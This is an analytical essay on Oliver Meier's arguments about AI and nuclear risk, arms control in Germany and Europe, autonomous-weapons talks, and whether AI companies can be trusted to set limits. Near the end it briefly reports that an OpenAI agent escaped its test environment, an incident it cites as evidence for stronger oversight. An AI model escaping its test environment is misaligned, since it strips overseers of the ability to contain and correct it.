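This is convincing about deliberate delegation, but Meier was concerned with how AI affects the information and fears of the people who decide, and had not predicted that AI would launch missiles by itself. Singer largely agreed with him about this influence on people, and thought AI was making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, misperception and weapons that leave less time to respond. A leader's self-confidence is also little protection if AI has shaped a briefing without the leader knowing. Shanahan considered this indirect influence a serious risk, for example when an analyst uses a language model for an assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning.

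Others expect AI to make nuclear forces safer in some respects. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi wrote in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that AI could improve how they process and verify information. Lin suggested using AI to identify people seeking entry and to flag, for human review, warning signs among people with access to nuclear weapons. Such tasks leave time for someone to review the results and correct an error before it does much harm.

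Meier granted that AI could improve awareness in a crisis and help inspectors find patterns that suggest a treaty violation, and he thought both uses were under-researched. Verification looks especially promising because inspectors can follow up a suspicious pattern before anyone acts on it. But an AI that helps inspectors find undeclared mobile launchers could also help military planners find them, so better verification may increase the fear of a disarming strike that Meier wanted to reduce. He did not discuss this conflict. Shanahan listed similar benefits but thought the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in launches, were likely to outweigh them.

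### Slowing the convergence

Meier wanted to slow AI's convergence with the research, production and military planning of weapons of mass destruction, though he called trying to slow AI's development itself "a fool's errand". He also wanted to prevent AI in conventional forces from leading to the use of these weapons. His measures included failsafe reviews, in which nuclear weapon states check that they can keep control of their weapons at all times, even with AI in the system. He suggested that these states pledge not to use AI to interfere with an adversary's nuclear command and control. He asked all countries to be as open as possible about AI experiments in biodefence, which others can easily mistake for offensive work. Above all, he wanted China and the United States to reach an understanding on guardrails against military misuse.

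Failsafe reviews are the most practical of these, because a government can carry one out without trusting anyone or giving away secrets. The United States conducted one in 2022. A review guards against a country's own mistakes but does little to reassure an adversary who never sees the results. Openness about biodefence would help reduce that adversary's suspicion, but Meier didn't say how laboratories should explain their work without spreading dangerous methods.

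Meier's colleagues at the European Leadership Network developed some of these ideas further in *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*. It pairs each recommendation with questions for officials, such as whether clear protocols exist for human override when an autonomous system fails. It also recommends that states keep humans involved in identifying nuclear targets and pledge not to attack an adversary's nuclear command systems by any means. This pledge is better than Meier's, which covers only interference that uses AI. A government whose warning radars have just failed will not care much whether AI was involved, and would have trouble finding out.

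Lin doubted that agreements to limit AI in nuclear command could work, because he considered them fundamentally unverifiable. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing its code, which its owner can disguise. He expected more from each country's restraint in its own systems. Su and colleagues proposed a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, along with rules for behaviour modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Compliance with such rules is easier to check because other countries can observe how ships and aircraft behave.

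The Lima statement achieved a small part of the US-China understanding Meier wanted, less than five months after he wrote. It did not limit AI in warning, planning or conventional weapons. Since then, New START has ended and the 2026 NPT review conference has closed without an agreed outcome. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement may be easier to reach on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear questions.

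Meier's approach depends on separating AI in the weapons field from AI elsewhere. This seems feasible for launch authority and dedicated warning systems, because governments decide what to install, but it is much harder for conventional forces. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Most of that time pressure came from the short distance and the missile's speed, but the case shows how a conventional weapon with AI can create a nuclear danger even if nuclear command uses no AI.

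General models are the most difficult case. A model that predicts toxicity so that drug companies can avoid it can also help a weapons designer, and a language model that summarises news for a ministry may also summarise intelligence in a crisis. Governments can still control materials, vet laboratories and make analysts disclose their use of AI. But to make the model itself less useful for weapons, its developer has to leave out some knowledge or restrict who may use it. That would be a small limit on AI itself, and Meier does not explain in his commentary how it would fit with leaving AI's development alone.

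## Who should set the limits: Germany, Europe and the AI companies

In 2022 Meier wanted the German government to restrain new military technology, starting with its own armed forces. In 2026 he wanted governments to impose rules on AI companies because he expected no help from them.

### What Germany would give up

In November 2022, while Germany was drafting its first National Security Strategy, Meier, Brzoska and eight colleagues set out what the strategy should contain. Their paper, *Für eine umfassende, globale und aktive Abrüstungs- und Rüstungskontrollpolitik* ("For a comprehensive, global and active disarmament and arms control policy"), objected to rules that only restrain others. It argued that if Berlin wanted limits on cyber operations and on autonomous weapons (those that select and attack targets without further human action once activated), it should say which military options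 it would give up itself.

This makes sense as a bargaining move, since other governments have little reason to trust a proposal that requires no sacrifice from its sponsor. But the article does not name any option, and Germany had already made the easy promise in 2021, when its governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human control, which few armies want. A harder promise would be never to let a drone attack people unless a soldier has approved the target. Some attacks that a more autonomous drone would complete would then fail, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Germany could also promise to report software flaws to the manufacturer instead of saving them for its own cyber operations.

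Meier and colleagues also wanted Germany to be required to assess how a weapon would affect arms control before buying it. They pointed to the Future Combat Air System, a fighter aircraft project of Germany, France and Spain, where an expert group was already studying the responsible use of new technologies. They thought missile defence needed such a check most, because it had fuelled arms races before. If a country buys defences that can shoot down half of all incoming missiles, an opponent that wants 50 to reach their targets may respond by aiming 100 at it instead.

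Assessment before purchase suits AI well because a ministry can still insist that operators be able to stop or override a system, and it doesn't have to wait for a treaty. The weakness is that a ministry that wants a weapon is unlikely to reject it in its own assessment. The authors proposed an independent advisory council on disarmament but gave nobody a veto over purchases.

They also wanted the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research and development, to support new weapons projects only if arms control initiatives accompany them. The fund's rules already exclude lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people. That rule is narrower than the proposed condition but probably harder to evade, since officials can check whether a project breaks it. A government could meet the proposed condition by putting forward an initiative it knows others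 will reject.

### Europe without the great powers

In *Yes, we can?*, a policy brief for IFSH, Meier (2020) argued that Europeans could keep multilateral arms control going while Russia and the United States turned against it. No European state was then prepared to follow the Trump administration out of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. Germany's UN ambassador had told the Security Council that the United States broke international law by leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany were still carrying out that deal with Russia and China, despite other disagreements. Europeans had also pushed to give the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons new means of identifying who was behind chemical attacks, despite Russian threats to block its work.

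Meier admitted that most of this was improvised. He thought that for a lasting policy, the EU needed to replace its 2003 strategy and find better ways to shield disarmament organisations from great-power influence. It also needed protection against secondary sanctions, which the United States uses to shut foreign companies out of its market if they trade with countries it has sanctioned.

The brief now looks too optimistic. Russia left Open Skies in 2021, and in 2025 Britain, France and Germany themselves triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The brief's point about secondary sanctions has held up much better. European efforts to keep up legitimate trade with Iran had largely failed because companies could not risk losing the American market. The order of June 2026 that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models showed a similar dependence. Europeans can set limits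 for their own armed forces but have much less say over the suppliers.

### From Berlin to Geneva

The brief also mentioned "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control", a project of the German Foreign Office. At the project's Berlin conference in March 2019, Foreign Minister Heiko Maas called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for effective human control over all lethal ones, Partan reported in *Germany Seeks Control for New Weapons*. Maas also wanted a dialogue on missile technology, norms for cyberspace, and a permanent body of experts under the Biological Weapons Convention.

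The third conference, on 28 June 2024, brought together 190 experts on AI and weapons of mass destruction, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024). In a commentary for the conference, Meier called Germany's role "pioneering", though this is hardly an independent verdict. He hoped that experts and officials could agree on guardrails there. Such meetings can help governments understand a problem early, but the ban Maas proposed still did not exist seven years later.

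The main forum for negotiating such a ban is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In his 2024 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Meier praised its expert group for working out what the law of war requires of weapons that act without human control. He expected the results to matter for nuclear weapons too, because armed forces face similar pressure in both fields to decide faster.

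The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. By August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention, just over half its members. Midway through the review conference in November, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was higher.

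But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block the rest. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Germany was not among the sponsors, despite Maas's plan. ABC News (2026) reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States.

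In the 2022 article, Meier and colleagues point to a way around such a veto: willing states can negotiate among themselves, as they did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. They thought these treaties also influenced countries outside them, and cited the United States' announcement in June 2022 that it would follow important principles of the landmine ban. Later events count against this view. In November 2024 the United States agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty.

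Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than mines, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets. A treaty among willing states would still bind their militaries and force Germany to say what it is prepared to give up.

### More pressure on Russia

Russia's conduct in Geneva supports a criticism from SWP, Meier's former institute. Schneider (2024), in *Deutschland und die Zukunft der nuklearen Rüstungskontrolle* ("Germany and the future of nuclear arms control"), complained that most contributions to the German debate do not plausibly explain why today's Russia or China would do what Berlin wants. Schneider was writing about nuclear arms control, not AI, but the complaint fits the 2022 article. That article suggested that Germany could encourage new American-Russian talks by making clear that smaller arsenals were in Europe's interest,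 but this gave President Putin no obvious reason to agree.

Schneider's answer was pressure, because a government may accept limits on its own weapons if it fears the other side's build-up more. He therefore wanted Germany to stick to its plans for land-based intermediate-range weapons that can hit urgent, high-value targets in the Russian heartland, while NATO offered to remove or cap such weapons on both sides. NATO did something similar in 1979, when it announced new missiles and offered talks, and a 1987 treaty eliminated that class of missile. Schneider also wanted Europe to expand its missile defences energetically, although Meier and his co-authors had singled these out as a cause of arms races.

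Schneider explains better than Meier why an unwilling government might bargain. But the 1987 treaty also depended on Gorbachev. Weapons that threaten time-critical targets also give Russia a reason to shoot early or to rely on faster, more automated warning. Meier described a similar danger in 2024. Schneider accepted that his approach carries risks for stability and recommended intensive use of the confidential crisis channels between Washington and Moscow.

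Pressure is also less promising for autonomous weapons than for missiles, because limits on software are hard to verify. Schneider argued that Germany can influence Russia's nuclear arsenal only through the United States, and on autonomous weapons the United States itself wants fewer restrictions.

### Meier's case against the companies

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) about AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research on what happens inside AI models, spoke at the presentation. Meier responded two weeks later in *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (2026), subtitled "Count the private sector out" and published by the European Leadership Network.

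Meier began with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of them warned politicians about their invention, and Robert Oppenheimer used his prestige in Washington to promote controls. They failed, and some suffered serious consequences for trying. Meier wrote that Olah's appearance "could have been an Oppenheimer moment".

In Meier's reading, Olah instead blamed incentives and left others to deal with the damage. Olah said that no mechanism existed for sharing the benefits of AI with poor countries. Meier also quoted him as saying that a lab could not answer certain questions, and took this as his reply to the Pope's warning about psychological harm to young people. Meier found it most telling that Olah did not mention war. The Pope had written that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, and had asked for personal responsibility, time for moral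 reflection and protection of civilians. Meier concluded that governments, especially legislators, would have to impose any meaningful regulation.

The comparison with Oppenheimer supports Meier's argument less than it first appears to. In June 1945 Oppenheimer sat on the scientific panel that saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which he helped to write in 1946, proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Like Olah, he wanted people outside the laboratory to take control, but he offered a plan and Olah did not. Olah also helped to found a company that sells its technology, whereas Oppenheimer worked for the government that owned the bomb. Olah therefore has more influence over the product and more reason to protect its sales, which supports Meier's suspicion.

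### What Olah said

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI lab, including Anthropic, is under commercial and geopolitical pressure that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that pride and ambition add to it. These pressures influence even sincere people, he said, so there must be people outside them who insist on safety. He ended by asking religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments "to push events in a better direction".

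The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* took the speech to mean that the development of the most advanced AI cannot be left to the labs. This is close to Meier's conclusion. If good intentions give way to competition, the obvious remedy is a rule that applies to every competitor, so that no company loses business by being careful. But Olah never mentioned law or regulation. He asked for "informed critics" and "moral voices", whom a company can ignore. Meier was right that Olah left out regulation, but he treated a useful admission as an evasion.

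Meier was also harsher on Olah than the context justifies. Olah raised the global sharing of AI's gains as a hard problem that most discussions miss, which is more than the "shrug" Meier heard. Olah's remark about questions that a lab cannot answer was about what a flourishing life would look like once AI is everywhere, and one example was parents' worries about their children's minds. Meier contrasted this remark with the Pope's charge that some businesses thrive on human weakness. Companies can answer that charge for their own products, but Olah did not address it.

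Olah's silence about war in one short speech cannot establish Anthropic's policy on war, let alone that of the whole industry. As Meier acknowledged, Olah had seven minutes, and he used part of them on his own research into the nature of AI models. Meier also writes little about the nuclear war in his commentary's title. He mentions that the Pope described a growing nuclear risk, but does not explain how AI would cause such a war or what a company could do to prevent it. He explained this better in 2024, when most of the dangers he saw in nuclear command came from governments' own warning systems and military plans.

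### When the government is the customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of his argument than the speech. The company demanded safeguards to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the European Business Review. Meier mentioned that Anthropic had refused to abandon its principles on human control in warfare, and thought Olah should have talked about it. But the episode counts against his conclusion, because the government wanted to remove limits that the company supported. Meier's 2013 definition of arms control included control exercised by people outside government, and Anthropic's refusal is a good example.

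Meier wrote that Anthropic had still actively supported the American war against Iran, and he suspected that it badly wanted the Pentagon's business back. Neither point contradicts the company's position, since its two exclusions leave most military uses open, but they show how little a company's limits cover. Anthropic can also change its terms, and the Pentagon can buy from a supplier with fewer restrictions. A law would last longer, but a legislature would have to be willing to restrain its own government.

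The United States had no such law by early December 2026. In a voluntary accord with President Trump signed on 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Auditors should learn more than the outside critics Olah asked for, but a company can leave the accord without breaking the law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. These proposals are much closer to what Meier wanted, though none had become law.

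A regulator that can block an AI model does not necessarily limit what the armed forces do with an approved one. The EU's AI Act deliberately exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The purchasing rules that Meier and his co-authors proposed in 2022 would therefore do more to limit military AI than a general call to regulate companies.

His colleague Nikita Gryazin divided the responsibilities more carefully in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). More than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others had met in Rome on 16 July 2026 and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The word "reckless" would let every nuclear-armed state describe its own integration as careful.

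Gryazin wrote that states bear the main responsibility for nuclear operations because they control the arsenals, doctrine and command systems. In his view, developers must provide transparency, access for testing, and systems that people can monitor and halt. He also cited a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment, and concluded that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough. His conclusion supports Meier's distrust of the companies, but governments still need their help, because regulators will struggle to test a model properly if its developer does not cooperate.

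### Did Meier change his mind?

In 2024 Meier thought the dominance of a few big companies made regulators' work easier. He wrote that these companies "have agency" and in some cases probably more political influence than small states. In 2026 he quoted the Pope's warning that power in few hands tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. The two views are compatible, since a few companies are easy to find but may still be strong enough to resist regulation. In 2024 he also assumed that governments would make the rules, although he welcomed a draft UN pact that promised to involve industry. He seems to have since lost his hope that companies would help, but one speech is a weak reason to give it up.

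His view on speed may have moved further. In 2024 he wanted to slow AI's convergence with weapons of mass destruction but thought trying to slow AI itself was futile. Two years later he quoted, with evident approval, the Pope's call for politics capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He did not mention his earlier view, and quoting the Pope does not show that he now wants slower AI development. But the regulation he asks for would probably slow the companies in some areas, and he has not said how much slowing he would accept.
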